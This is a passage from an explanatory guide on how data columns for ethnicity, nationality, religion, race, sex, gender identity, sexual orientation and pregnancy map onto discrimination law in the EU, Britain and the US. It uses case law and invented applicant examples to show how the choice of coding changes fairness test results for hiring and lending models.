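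The first part of the reasoning is easier to defend, because someone born in Nairobi to Danish diplomats would also have had to send a passport. Under the second part, oddly, a rule that burdens Bosnians, Somalis and Turks is legally safer for the lender than one that burdens only Bosnians.

The court moved away from that result in December 2025, in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge*. A Danish law requires some districts to reduce their share of public family housing, and tenants can lose their homes as a result. A district qualifies if it has met at least two of four criteria on unemployment, education, crime and income for five years, and if more than half its residents are "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries". Districts with similar social problems but fewer such residents do not have to reduce their share.

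Danish law defines the group by combining a person's own birthplace with their parents' birthplace and nationality. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered each of these facts neutral on its own, but held that the combination could amount to ethnic origin. This was so even though the group included many ethnic origins, because the directive would otherwise stop working whenever several groups suffered the same treatment. The court recalled a 2008 case about a Belgian employer who had publicly said he would not hire "allochtonen", roughly "immigrants". According to the court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the disadvantage in indirect discrimination also need not fall on only one ethnic origin.

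De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, welcome the change but object that one characteristic is still never enough to establish ethnic origin. In practice, they argue, a surname or skin colour can by itself mark someone as belonging to an ethnic group. Governments could exploit this by writing rules around a single unprotected fact. This is a weakness, but the judgment leaves a partial way round it. Courts may look at the background to a rule, such as its preparatory documents, and direct discrimination requires only that ethnic origin was decisive in adopting the rule. An employer who rejected every application with an Arabic surname might leave evidence of the reason in emails or instructions to staff.

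The EU court left the final decision to the Danish courts. On 23 November 2026, in a separate case about 91 terminated leases in Helsingør, Denmark's Supreme Court held that the "non-Western" criterion is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin. It found no evidence that the terminations disadvantaged particular ethnic groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. The court's notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), says that using the criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The tenants' lawyer replied that the judges had looked more at the wording of the law than at how it worked in practice.

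The EU court can therefore treat data on birthplace, parents' birthplace and nationality as evidence of ethnic origin, while the Danish court treats the same three columns as a neutral description. The EU court's interpretation binds courts in other member states that face the same issue, but the Danish ruling does not. Outside Denmark, a tester should expect the three columns together to count for more than any one of them.

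### When a religious group is also an ethnic group

Britain outlawed race discrimination decades before it introduced a general ban on religious discrimination at work in 2003. Until then, people who faced discrimination because of their religion had an incentive to show that they also belonged to an ethnic group.

In *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983), a private school in Birmingham refused a place to a Sikh boy unless he cut his hair and stopped wearing a turban. The Court of Appeal held that Sikhs were only a religious group. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. Lord Fraser said an ethnic group must have a long shared history that it keeps alive and a cultural tradition of its own. A common language, literature, religion or geographical origin can also help show that a group is ethnic, as can being a minority. Converts and people who marry into the group can belong to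 it. The Lords held that Sikhs met this test and that the turban rule was indirect race discrimination that the school could not justify.

JFS, a state-funded Jewish school in London, raised the opposite problem. British law allowed oversubscribed faith schools to select pupils by religion but not by race. JFS gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish, which required the mother to be Jewish by descent or Orthodox conversion. The school turned down a boy, known as M, who practised Judaism and had a Jewish father. His mother, an Italian and former Catholic, had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue.

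In *R (E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), five of the nine Supreme Court justices found that the school had directly discriminated by race when it refused a place to a boy, M. Its admissions test depended on his mother's status, not his own beliefs, so it was a test of ethnic origin even though the reason for it was religious. Two other justices found unjustified indirect discrimination. The last two found no race discrimination, because a boy with an equally Italian mother would have been admitted if she had converted under Orthodox authority. The majority held that the test was still ethnic because that boy would also have relied on his mother's status. The school later switched to a test of religious practice, such as attending synagogue.

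A column's heading is therefore a poor guide to its legal meaning. A school database might store both "recognised as Jewish" and "attends synagogue" under religion, but after this ruling the first also bears on race.

British tribunals have not treated Muslims as an ethnic group, because they come from many peoples and speak many languages. Muslims could still sometimes bring race claims before 2003. In *J H Walker v Hussain*, decided in the 1990s, an employer had banned holidays during its busiest months and disciplined workers who took a day off for Eid. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that the ban was indirect race discrimination because most of the workers affected were of South Asian origin.

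The overlap between religion and ethnic origin matters in the EU because the directives protect religion only at work. A Muslim tenant rejected by a landlord's scoring model may instead have a claim based on ethnic origin, if the model disadvantages people of certain origins. But testing a model by ethnic origin cannot replace testing it by religion. Simson and colleagues argue that research on race does not make up for the lack of research on religion, even though the two often go together, because the two kinds of discrimination can compound each other.

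### One applicant in six columns

Salma is an invented applicant for an office job. She was born in Rotterdam to Moroccan-born parents, has Dutch and Moroccan nationality, and is Muslim. The table lists six possible data columns. For each column, it shows what would be recorded about Salma, whether that would distinguish her from an applicant of Dutch descent with no religion, and which grounds of discrimination it would be relevant to in three legal systems.

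| Column | Salma's entry | Distinguishes her? | EU directives | *Equality Act 2010* | US employment law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Netherlands | No | One factor in ethnic origin | Race (national origins) | National origin |
| Main nationality | Dutch | No | One factor in ethnic origin, but not a ground | Race (nationality) | Citizenship rules in immigration law |
| All nationalities | Dutch and Moroccan | Yes | As above | Race (nationality) | As above, and a clue to national origin |
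| Parents' birthplace | Morocco | Yes | One factor in ethnic origin | Race (ethnic or national origins) | National origin |
| Self-described ethnicity | Moroccan Dutch | Yes, if the form allows the answer | Evidence of ethnic origin | Race (ethnic origins) | Race or national origin |
| Religion | Muslim | Yes | Religion; one factor in ethnic origin | Religion or belief | Religion |

The two columns that a company is most likely to hold, country of birth and main nationality, do not distinguish her at all. To see what this does to a test, suppose that 1,000 people apply and a model selects 470:

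- 750 were born in the Netherlands to parents also born there. The model selects 375 (50%).
- 120 were born in the Netherlands to parents born in Morocco, like Salma. It selects 36 (30%).
- 30 were born in Morocco, as were their parents. It selects 9 (30%).
- 100 are citizens of other EU countries and were born there, as were their parents. It selects 50 (50%).

Everyone in the first three groups has Dutch nationality. The result of the test depends on which column the tester uses:

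| Column | Groups and selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Netherlands 411/870 (47.2%); abroad 59/130 (45.4%) | 0.96 |
| Main nationality | Dutch 420/900 (46.7%); other 50/100 (50%) | 0.93 |
| Parents' birthplace | Morocco 45/150 (30%); elsewhere 425/850 (50%) | 0.60 |

Only the third column shows the gap between applicants of Moroccan descent and the others. By nationality, foreigners are selected slightly more often than Dutch citizens. By country of birth, the company's EU recruits raise the selection rate of the "born abroad" group, while most applicants of Moroccan descent are in the "Netherlands" group, where 750 others outnumber them.

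After *Jyske Finans*, a ratio of 0.60 by parents' birthplace does not prove ethnic discrimination. Morocco has both Arab and Amazigh (Berber) populations, and a child of Dutch parents who once worked in Casablanca could also be in the group. A tester could strengthen the evidence with second nationality, home language or the applicants' own descriptions, if the company may lawfully collect them.

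In much of Europe, birthplace is almost the only data available. *The Terms of Ethnoracial Equality* reports that Sweden, like most continental European states, keeps no official statistics on ethnic origin, race or colour. Sweden does record where residents and their parents were born, and in 2016 these records showed that over 30% of residents were born abroad or had a parent who was. Such records don't identify immigrants' grandchildren. If Salma has a daughter with a man who was also born in Rotterdam to Moroccan parents, the records will show that the girl and both her parents were born in the Netherlands, but an employer may still treat her differently because of her surname or appearance.

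### Nationality in the Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax office used nationality in a risk-classification model that scored applications for the childcare allowance it pays to parents. Staff then checked applications with high scores by hand. The model contributed to an affair in which the office, for years, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud or demanded back large sums over small errors. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

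In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported three violations in how the office handled nationality. In May 2018 the office still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted by January 2014. It had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in its risk model. It had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. Nationality had some relevance to the allowance, because foreign applicants must be living in the country lawfully, but the authority found that the office did not need it for the risk scores or the fraud searches. It called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million.

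These were findings under data protection law, which does not have the Racial Equality Directive's exception for nationality. A tester who checked the model only against the directive could have classified the indicator as citizenship and examined it no further.

The indicator also shows how nationality differs from ethnic origin. It had two values, Dutch and not Dutch. Salma is Dutch, so the indicator alone would not have raised her score, but it would have raised that of a German engineer in Eindhoven. Removing it would have protected the engineer, but only a comparison by origin could show whether the rest of the process treated people of Moroccan descent fairly. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, made that comparison and reported in 2022 that the tax office had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than others. It considered the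 difference large enough to presume discrimination, which leaves the tax office to prove otherwise in individual cases.

### Race as several measurements

Even a form that asks directly about race records only one version of the answer. Hanna, Denton, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race, which fairness research usually treats as one fixed value, has several dimensions that researchers can measure separately. They borrow a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth:

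- racial identity, which is how a person describes themselves in their own words
- self-classification, which is the box they tick on a form with set options
- observed race, which is what other people take them to be
- reflected race, which is what they believe other people take them to be
- phenotype, such as skin colour and hair
- ancestry, whether from family knowledge or a genetic test

The dimensions of race can differ for one person. Salma may call herself Moroccan Dutch, tick "other" on a British form and look southern European to a stranger. Hanna and colleagues advise choosing the dimension that fits the process under study. If landlords turn people away after a viewing, observed race is the most relevant. If a recruiter sees only a written application, the relevant dimension is the race the recruiter infers from the name.

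The advice fits discrimination law well. In Britain, an employer who rejects someone in the mistaken belief that they are Roma directly discriminates because of race, whatever the applicant's ancestry. Testing for indirect discrimination requires knowing who actually belongs to the disadvantaged group, so ancestry, language or self-description is more useful. Roy and colleagues similarly suggest asking the people affected when identity matters, but getting labels from outside observers when the aim is to counter stereotypes.

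Recording observed race is difficult in practice because someone has to guess it from photographs or names, which many applicants would find offensive and privacy law may forbid. Observers also disagree with one another. For most employers, the realistic choice is to keep applicants' self-classification and state in the test report that a recruiter may have perceived their race differently.

### Middle Eastern and North African people in US data

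How people classify themselves depends on the categories a form offers. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets the categories for federal data. Its 1997 standards divided people into five races: white, Black, Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander. A separate question asked whether people were Hispanic or Latino. The white category included people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa, so Salma would have counted as white.

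The categories are also used well outside the census. JD Supra's *OMB Announced Finalized Overhaul to Federal Race & Ethnicity Data Collection Standards* (2024) explains that US employers with 100 or more staff use them in their annual workforce reports to the EEOC, which the agency now proposes to end. Suppose one of these employers has 200 white applicants, 20 of them with Middle Eastern or North African origins. It hires 4 of those 20 and 90 of the other 180, so the white selection rate is 94/200, or 47%. If Black applicants are also hired at 47%, a comparison by race shows no gap. With a separate category, the rate for Middle Eastern and North African applicants is 20%, against 50% for other white applicants, and the impact ratio is 0.40.

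US courts have not limited race discrimination claims to the census categories. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), a professor born in Iraq said that a college had denied him tenure because he was Arab. The college argued that an 1866 civil rights law did not allow one white person to sue another for race discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the law protects people from discrimination based on their ancestry or ethnic characteristics, whatever modern racial classifications say. The professor therefore had a possible race claim, but data with a standard race column could not have helped him prove it.

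In March 2024, OMB (2024) made "Middle Eastern or North African" a separate category, merged the race and ethnicity questions into one that allows several answers, and required agencies to collect more detail unless they obtain an exemption. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes the seven minimum categories now in use as "socio-political constructs" and not as an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. OMB made the change partly because many people had not recognised themselves in the old options. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* reports that Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African respondents regularly ticked "some other race".

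The revised standards remain in force, but agencies are adopting them slowly. In March 2026 OMB (2026) gave the large agencies and the EEOC another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* gives 28 March 2029 as the final date for compliance, but DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended* gives 28 September 2029. Talking Points Memo reports that the Census Bureau has dropped or delayed its plan to collect better data.

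For several years, US datasets will mix the two systems. A tester who combines an employer's records from before and after a change of form could see the number of white applicants fall and a new group appear, although the same kinds of people are applying. The tester cannot split the old "White" entries afterwards, because they do not record whether someone's family came from Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. The tester should analyse the two periods separately and report that the earlier data cannot show how Middle Eastern and North African applicants fared.

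## Matching data to the grounds of sex, gender identity and sexual orientation

A sex column usually has two values and an entry for almost every record, but the entry may show the sex recorded at birth, the sex on a passport or the person's own answer on a form. These agree for most people but often disagree for trans people, whose gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Courts in the EU, Britain and the United States have brought trans people under different legal grounds.

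### Sex, gender and legal sex

*Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) defines the terms that hospital databases tend to mix up. Sex is a person's status as male, female or intersex, based on characteristics such as anatomy, chromosomes and hormone levels. Intersex people have characteristics that do not follow the usual male or female pattern. Staff normally assign sex at birth by looking at the baby's genitals.

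Gender includes a person's gender identity, such as man, woman or non-binary, and the roles and stereotypes that other people apply to them. Legal sex is the sex shown on official documents. A trans person can have more than one legal sex at the same time, because their birth certificate, passport and driving licence may not match.

### Gender reassignment as sex discrimination in the EU

The leading EU case is the European Court of Justice's *P. v S. and Cornwall County Council* (1996). P. was a manager in an educational establishment run by the council. In April 1992 she told its director of studies that she intended to undergo gender reassignment. She began to dress and live as a woman and had some minor operations. In September the employer gave her three months' notice. The employer said the post was redundant. According to the order that referred the case to the European court, the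 true reason was her plan to transition, although there was also a redundancy.

The tribunal in Truro thought that British law did not protect P. from the dismissal. English law still classed her as male, and the employer would also have dismissed a woman who planned to become a man. The UK government and the European Commission argued that the dismissal was therefore not sex discrimination under EU law either.

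The court disagreed, holding that the sex equality directive covers more than treatment based on being a man or a woman, and that a dismissal for gender reassignment is based "essentially if not exclusively" on sex. It compared P. with people of the sex she was deemed to belong to before she transitioned. The employer had treated her worse than a man who went on living as a man. The court added that tolerating such discrimination would fail to respect her dignity and freedom.

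The court did not explain what was wrong with the UK's comparison. Its appeal to dignity would support protecting people on almost any ground, so its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of comparator. That choice is open to objection too, because the man who kept his job differed from P. in having no plan to transition. The court also dealt only with someone who "intends to undergo, or has undergone" reassignment, which leaves it unclear whether EU sex equality law covers a person who identifies with another gender but does not plan reassignment.

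A trans applicant in the EU can therefore bring a sex discrimination claim over treatment that a two-valued sex column cannot reveal. Whether she is recorded as "female" or "male", the column does not distinguish her from the many other applicants with the same value.

### A separate ground in Britain

Britain responded to P.'s case in 1999 by making gender reassignment a ground of its own, and the *Equality Act 2010* kept it separate from sex. Section 7 protects anyone who proposes to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone a process, or part of one, to reassign their sex by changing "physiological or other attributes". The section does not require surgery. In 2020 an employment tribunal held that the ground covered an engineer at Jaguar Land Rover who identified as gender-fluid, though its rulings do not bind other tribunals.

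The act did not specify whether a trans woman can also be a woman under the sex ground. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, adults can obtain a certificate that changes their legal gender "for all purposes", unless other legislation provides an exception. By June 2024, only 8,464 people had ever obtained one, while estimates based on census data put the number of trans people at about 96,000 in England and Wales and 20,000 in Scotland.

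The dispute reached the courts through a Scottish law that set a target of 50% women among the non-executive members of public boards. Ministers issued guidance that counted trans women with a gender recognition certificate towards the target, and a feminist campaign group challenged the guidance. In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the *Equality Act 2010* refer to biological sex, by which it meant a person's sex at birth.

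Pregnancy was one of their main reasons. The act protects a "woman" from unfavourable treatment because of her pregnancy. If a certificate changed a person's sex under the act, a pregnant trans man with a certificate would be legally male and lose that protection.

The judges also thought the alternative would produce groups that nobody could identify in practice. "Women" would include trans women with a certificate and exclude trans men with one, and employers have no right to know who holds a certificate. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, trans people with certificates would also have had greater rights than those without.

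The lower courts had reached the opposite result. Lady Haldane, who heard the case first, held that the wording of the 2004 act "could scarcely be clearer". The Scottish appeal court thought that "sex" could have its biological meaning in some sections of the *Equality Act 2010* and follow a person's certificate in others, which would have dealt with the pregnancy problem. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because people need to be able to predict what a statute requires of them. This is a strong reason when an employer has to apply the act without a judge. But the ruling also means that a certificate issued "for all purposes" has no effect on a person's sex under the main equality statute.

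The ruling leaves trans people with several kinds of claim. The court gave the example of a trans woman who performs best at an interview for a sales job. The manager takes her for a biological woman and gives the job to a man. She can claim direct sex discrimination because he perceived her as a woman, and she does not have to reveal her sex at birth. Her comparator is someone the manager would not have perceived as a woman. If he rejected her for being trans, she can claim on the ground of gender reassignment instead.

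Since January 2024 the act has also let people outside a protected group claim indirect discrimination if a rule puts them at the same disadvantage as the group. A trans woman can therefore claim when a rule that disadvantages women also disadvantages her. Equal pay claims are harder, because the claimant needs a real comparator of the opposite sex. The court accepted that, under its reading, some trans women lose this claim and some trans men gain it.

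Most of the public argument since then has been about access to single-sex services. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, revised its code of practice for services to follow the ruling, and the new code took effect on 5 August 2026 (law firm Hill Dickinson, *EHRC's updated statutory code of practice now in force*, 2026). The campaign group Sex Matters had told the Supreme Court that uncertainty about the law made many organisations reluctant to treat women as a distinct group. Scottish Trans objects that the code leaves trans people with less access to their rights than before the ruling (*Our thoughts on the EHRC's updated Code of Practice*, 2026).

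According to Good Law Project's *EHRC guidance* (2026), the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear three people who want permission to appeal against a High Court decision on the EHRC's earlier interim guidance. Good Law Project, a campaign organisation, supports their case.

Anyone testing a hiring model in Britain therefore needs two columns, one for sex at birth and one for gender reassignment. A single question about "legal sex" mixes the two. If 7% of trans applicants had gender recognition certificates, roughly the share implied by the figures before the court, most trans women would have to answer "male" and a few could answer "female".

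### Bostock and the comparison of individuals

US employment law lists sex but mentions neither gender identity nor sexual orientation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court decided three cases together. Employers had fired Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league and Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay. Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when she was hired, was fired after she wrote that she would live and work as a woman.

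In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that dismissing someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The majority assumed, for the sake of argument, that "sex" meant only the biological distinction between male and female. It based its reasoning on the words "because of", which require a but-for test, in which a court changes one fact at a time and checks whether the outcome changes.

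If an employer has a man and a woman who are equally good employees and both attracted to men, and dismisses only the man, he would have kept his job if he had been a woman. The same reasoning applies if an employer keeps a woman who was identified as female at birth but dismisses an otherwise identical employee who was identified as male at birth. Sex need not be the only or main cause of the dismissal.

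The dissenting justices objected to the comparison. According to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County*, Justice Alito pointed out that the man and the woman in the first example differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. Justice Kavanaugh argued that, in ordinary speech, people would say Bostock and Zarda lost their jobs because they were gay, not because they were men. The majority replied that people in conversation name the most important cause, while the statute covers every but-for cause.

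Alito's objection has an exact counterpart in data. Imagine that a model rejects Tom, who is gay. Whether a but-for test picks this up depends on how his file describes him:

| Tom's file | After changing only his sex | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: male; partner: male | A woman with a male partner | Changes to accept |
| Sex: male; orientation: gay | A woman who is gay | Still reject |

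The first version of the file reproduces the majority's comparison, and the second reproduces Alito's. Under US employment law, Tom has a claim under either version. The majority considered an employer who asks applicants to tick a box if they are gay or transgender, but who sees no information about their sex. It held that a rule based on the box would still break Title VII, just as refusing everyone who ticked a box marked "black or Catholic" would. A US tester should therefore treat an orientation column as part of the sex ground, even if changing the sex column doesn't change the model's output.

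Comparing selection rates by sex can miss discrimination against gay applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, five people in each group are gay, and the model rejects all ten. It accepts 57 of the other 95 men and 57 of the other 95 women. Both selection rates are 57%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The majority in Bostock v. Clayton County said that treating men and women equally as groups is no defence, because Title VII protects individuals. On that reasoning, an employer who rejected these ten applicants for being gay would be liable to each of them.

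### Sex in US school sports

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled less favourably for trans people under another statute, Title IX, which forbids sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* concerned a transgender girl who had taken puberty blockers and hormones. A state law kept her off her school's girls' cross-country and track teams. The court upheld that law and a similar one in Idaho.

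Justice Kavanaugh, now writing for the majority, held that "sex" in Title IX means biological sex, the word's ordinary meaning when Congress passed the statute in the early 1970s. Regulations from 1975 also allow separate teams for each sex, which the majority attributed to physical differences between men and women. The majority reasoned that Title VII generally requires employers to disregard sex, whereas Title IX lets schools separate athletes by it, so *Bostock* was "not relevant" to a case about sports.

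Advocates for trans people disagree about how far the ruling goes. The Alliance for Justice (2026) said it "flies in the face of" *Bostock*. NCLR's *What the Supreme Court Did Not Decide in West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026) calls the ruling narrow because it allows states to exclude transgender girls from girls' teams but does not require them to. The majority did leave open whether schools may let them play on those teams.

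The separate opinions make the conflict with *Bostock* look smaller than the Alliance for Justice suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026) explains that Justice Gorsuch, who wrote *Bostock*, thought his earlier opinion supported the result because both cases take sex to be biological. The three dissenting justices agreed, on narrower grounds, that the state law did not violate Title IX, but disagreed with the majority on the constitutional claim. Justice Jackson added that the court should have assumed a biological meaning of sex without deciding on one.

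The two cases show that the definition of sex does not settle whether the law protects trans people. Stephens won and B.P.J. lost under the same biological definition, because the statute in Stephens's case requires employers to ignore sex, while the one in B.P.J.'s case allows separate teams. *Bostock* still applies at work, as the lawyers Scheck and Raines (2026) explain in *Employment Implications of the Supreme Court's Decision Impacting Transgender Athletes*. The law is less clear for education decisions outside sports. Several lower courts had used *Bostock* to interpret Title IX, and the B.P.J. ruling rests so heavily on sports that it does not settle whether a college could reject a scholarship applicant for being trans.

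### Pregnancy

Pregnancy shows why comparing men with women can miss sex discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker, whom its selection committee considered the best candidate, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse the cost of her maternity absence. All the candidates were women, so the centre had not preferred a man. The European Court of Justice still held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

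A fairness test on the sex column could not have detected this, because without male applicants there is no male selection rate from which to calculate an impact ratio.

The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976). The company's disability plan paid employees who could not work because of sickness or accidents but excluded absences due to pregnancy. The court divided employees into pregnant women and non-pregnant people, and concluded that the exclusion was not based on sex because the second group included both sexes. Congress reversed the result in 1978 with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which defines sex discrimination in Title VII to include discrimination because of pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions.

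The two groups in *Gilbert*, pregnant women and nonpregnant persons, accurately describe the workforce, and a tester could build them from a pregnancy column. Congress thought it was a mistake to infer from them that sex played no part. Comparing men with all women can also hide discrimination against pregnant women. Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, ten of whom are pregnant. It hires 50 of the men, 45 of the 90 women who are not pregnant, and none of the pregnant women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 45% for women, an impact ratio of 0.90, even though the employer has rejected every pregnant applicant.

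Being a parent of young children can raise a similar problem. *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), which the US Supreme Court relied on in *Bostock*, involved a company that refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. About three quarters of the applicants were women, as were 75% to 80% of the people hired. Comparing hiring rates by sex alone would have shown little difference, or even an advantage for women. The Supreme Court still treated the policy as sex discrimination, because a father with children of the same age could get the job.

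In Britain, pregnancy and maternity are a separate ground, and a claimant can show unfavourable treatment without comparing herself with anyone. After *For Women Scotland*, this protection extends to a pregnant trans man whether or not he has a gender recognition certificate. A system that collects pregnancy data only when the sex field is "female" may have no record of his pregnancy.

### Sexual orientation

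The European court treated sexual orientation differently from gender reassignment. Lisa Grant worked for a British rail company that gave travel concessions to employees' opposite-sex partners. It refused one for her female partner, although the man who previously held her job had received one for his female partner. In *Grant v South-West Trains* (1998), the court held that this was not sex discrimination, because the company would also have refused a man with a male partner.

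The court had rejected a similar argument two years earlier in P.'s case, and the US majority would later reject this one in *Bostock*. Legislators closed the gap in 2000, when the Employment Equality Directive made sexual orientation a separate ground.

The same applicant may need a different legal ground depending on the country and the decision. If a hiring model rejects a man because he is gay, he would rely on sexual orientation in the EU and Britain and on sex in the United States. If a landlord's model rejects him, he can still rely on sexual orientation in Britain, but the EU directive does not cover housing. The US position on housing is less certain because the Fair Housing Act lists sex, but *Bostock* interpreted only Title VII.

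Lending raises the same difficulty. Simson and colleagues list sexual orientation and gender identity as protected under US lending law, but the statutes name neither, so protection depends on how courts and regulators interpret "sex".

The meaning of an orientation column also depends on how the sex column is defined. British law defines sexual orientation as attraction to people of the same sex, the opposite sex or either sex. The UK Supreme Court rejected a reading under which a trans woman attracted to women would have become legally lesbian on receiving a gender recognition certificate. Under the court's reading, the certificate does not change her orientation in law. She may well describe herself as a lesbian on a form, and the entry would then differ from the statutory category.

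Researchers have paid little attention to sexual orientation. Articles at two leading conferences on fairness and AI ethics mention race and gender about ten times as often, according to research that Simson and colleagues cite. Employers often lack data on sexual orientation, and applicants who have not come out at work have good reason to leave a question about it blank.

### Twenty trans women among 1,000 applicants

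An invented British employer shows how much the coding of one column can matter. It uses a model to choose among 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-trans women | 480 | 192 | 40% |
| Non-trans men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Trans women | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The tester can divide them in three ways:

| Coding | Groups and selection rates | Impact ratio |
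|---|---|---|
| Biological sex | Women 192/480 (40%); men 252/520 (48.5%) | 0.825 |
| Gender identity | Women 194/500 (38.8%); men 250/500 (50%) | 0.776 |
| Trans or not | Trans 2/20 (10%); all others 442/980 (45.1%) | 0.22 |

Moving the 20 trans women from one group to the other changes whether the ratio of selection rates meets the four-fifths threshold. The model appears to pass when they are coded by biological sex, which lowers the men's selection rate, and to fail when they are coded by gender identity, which lowers the women's rate. British law sets no such threshold, so it serves only as a benchmark here. With groups of about 500, chance would rarely produce either gap, so a British tester should investigate both results.

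After *For Women Scotland*, the relevant coding for a non-trans woman's claim of indirect sex discrimination is biological sex, which gives a ratio of 0.825. For a claim of indirect discrimination based on gender reassignment, the relevant comparison is between trans applicants and everyone else.

Gender identity does not match either ground exactly, but it can still be useful. If recruiters take most of the trans women for non-trans women, coding by gender identity roughly follows how recruiters perceive applicants, which is what counts in a claim like that of the woman who applied for the sales job. If the model has only the written application, the tester needs to find out what in it reveals sex. It would be a mistake to assume that the model based its decision on the self-described identity on a monitoring form it never received.

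*P. v S.* would suggest another comparison in an EU country. The court compared a trans woman with people of her former sex, so the tester would compare the 10% selection rate for trans women with the 50% rate for non-trans men, a ratio of 0.20. The claim would be for sex discrimination. In the United States, *Bostock* concerned intentional discrimination, which a gap in selection rates does not prove. The tester would have to show that the model, or the employer using it, rejects people for being trans.

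A sample of 20 people can reveal an extreme gap but is too small to measure its size precisely. If trans women had the same 45% chance of selection as everyone else, two or fewer of the 20 would be selected only about once in 1,100 times, so chance is a poor explanation. But the 95% confidence interval for their selection rate, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1% to 32%. Selecting one more trans woman would raise the impact ratio from 0.22 to 0.33.

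A smaller gap would be almost impossible to establish. If the model had selected seven of the 20, the ratio would be 0.78, again below the four-fifths line. But a ratio that low or lower would occur about a quarter of the time even if trans status made no difference.

Simson and colleagues recommend that researchers report uncertainty for small groups instead of dropping them or merging them with larger ones. In this example, the tester should give the counts and the interval with the ratio, then look at the 18 rejected applications. The model may, for instance, have marked applicants down because their current name differs from the one on an old certificate. Removing that rule might help trans applicants without changing the gap between non-trans women and men.

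### Errors in columns labelled "sex" or "gender"

The example assumes that the employer knows what each column records, but medical researchers often do not know this. Albert and Delano describe a "sex" field in hospital records that could contain sex assigned at birth, the sex or gender used for billing, or gender identity. Before hospitals added separate fields, some trans patients changed the entry so that staff would treat them with respect. What an "F" means could then depend on the local rules for changing records and the year someone entered it.

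Albert and Delano use "sex confusion" for a researcher's failure to establish what a dataset's sex field contains. They found no machine-learning paper using electronic health records that discussed how hospitals had gathered the sex data or what it meant. They use "sex/gender slippage" for treating the two terms as interchangeable. In a 2017 study of suicide risk, for example, Walsh and colleagues reported that "gender" helped to predict suicide attempts. The medical system that supplied the data began collecting specific information on gender identity only that year, so the variable was probably something else. The error matters because trans people have a higher risk of suicide, and researchers cannot use such a column to check whether the model accounts for that higher risk.

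A third mistake, which Albert and Delano call "sex obsession", is to treat sex at birth as the most relevant fact for nearly every purpose. Sex at birth gives a doctor less information than it seems to. For instance, women before and after menopause have different oestrogen levels but the same "F" in their records. They would prefer researchers to record the characteristic that is needed, such as which organs a patient has.

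This advice only partly applies to discrimination testing. A British tester needs sex at birth for some claims, even if it says little about an applicant's body, because the Supreme Court has defined the legal ground that way. The warning about sex confusion still applies fully, so the tester should find the original form, read the question and check whether the employer later changed it. Software that guesses gender from names or photographs adds further uncertainty.

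Some researchers have also reported using sex or gender data that their dataset does not contain. German Credit, which covers 1,000 borrowers, is one of the most popular datasets in fairness research. Simson and colleagues examined 22 papers that used it, and ten reported taking sex or gender from a column that does not contain enough information to determine either.

The column combines sex with marital status, and the code list that usually accompanies the dataset is wrong. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected list in 2019. The old list describes 310 borrowers as married, divorced or separated women, but their code also covers single men. Another 92 borrowers, described as married or widowed men, are single women. Someone who uses the old list to compare women with men would therefore include men among the 310 supposed women and at least 92 women among the 690 supposed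 men.

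## Recording the attribute and forming the groups

A tester needs a correct code list to know what the entries in a column mean, and also needs to know who supplied each entry. A person's own answer, a clerk's guess and a program's guess can differ, and they support different legal claims. The tester then has to decide which people to group together and whom to compare them with.

### Who supplies the label

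Labels come from the people themselves, from someone who observes them, or from software that infers the attribute from a name, an address or an image.

| Source | What it records | Claim it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves, within the form's options | Indirect discrimination, where membership of the group matters | Some people leave the question blank or hide the answer |
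| Observer's judgement | How someone else perceives them | Direct discrimination after an interview or a viewing | The tester's observer may see people differently from the person who made the decision |
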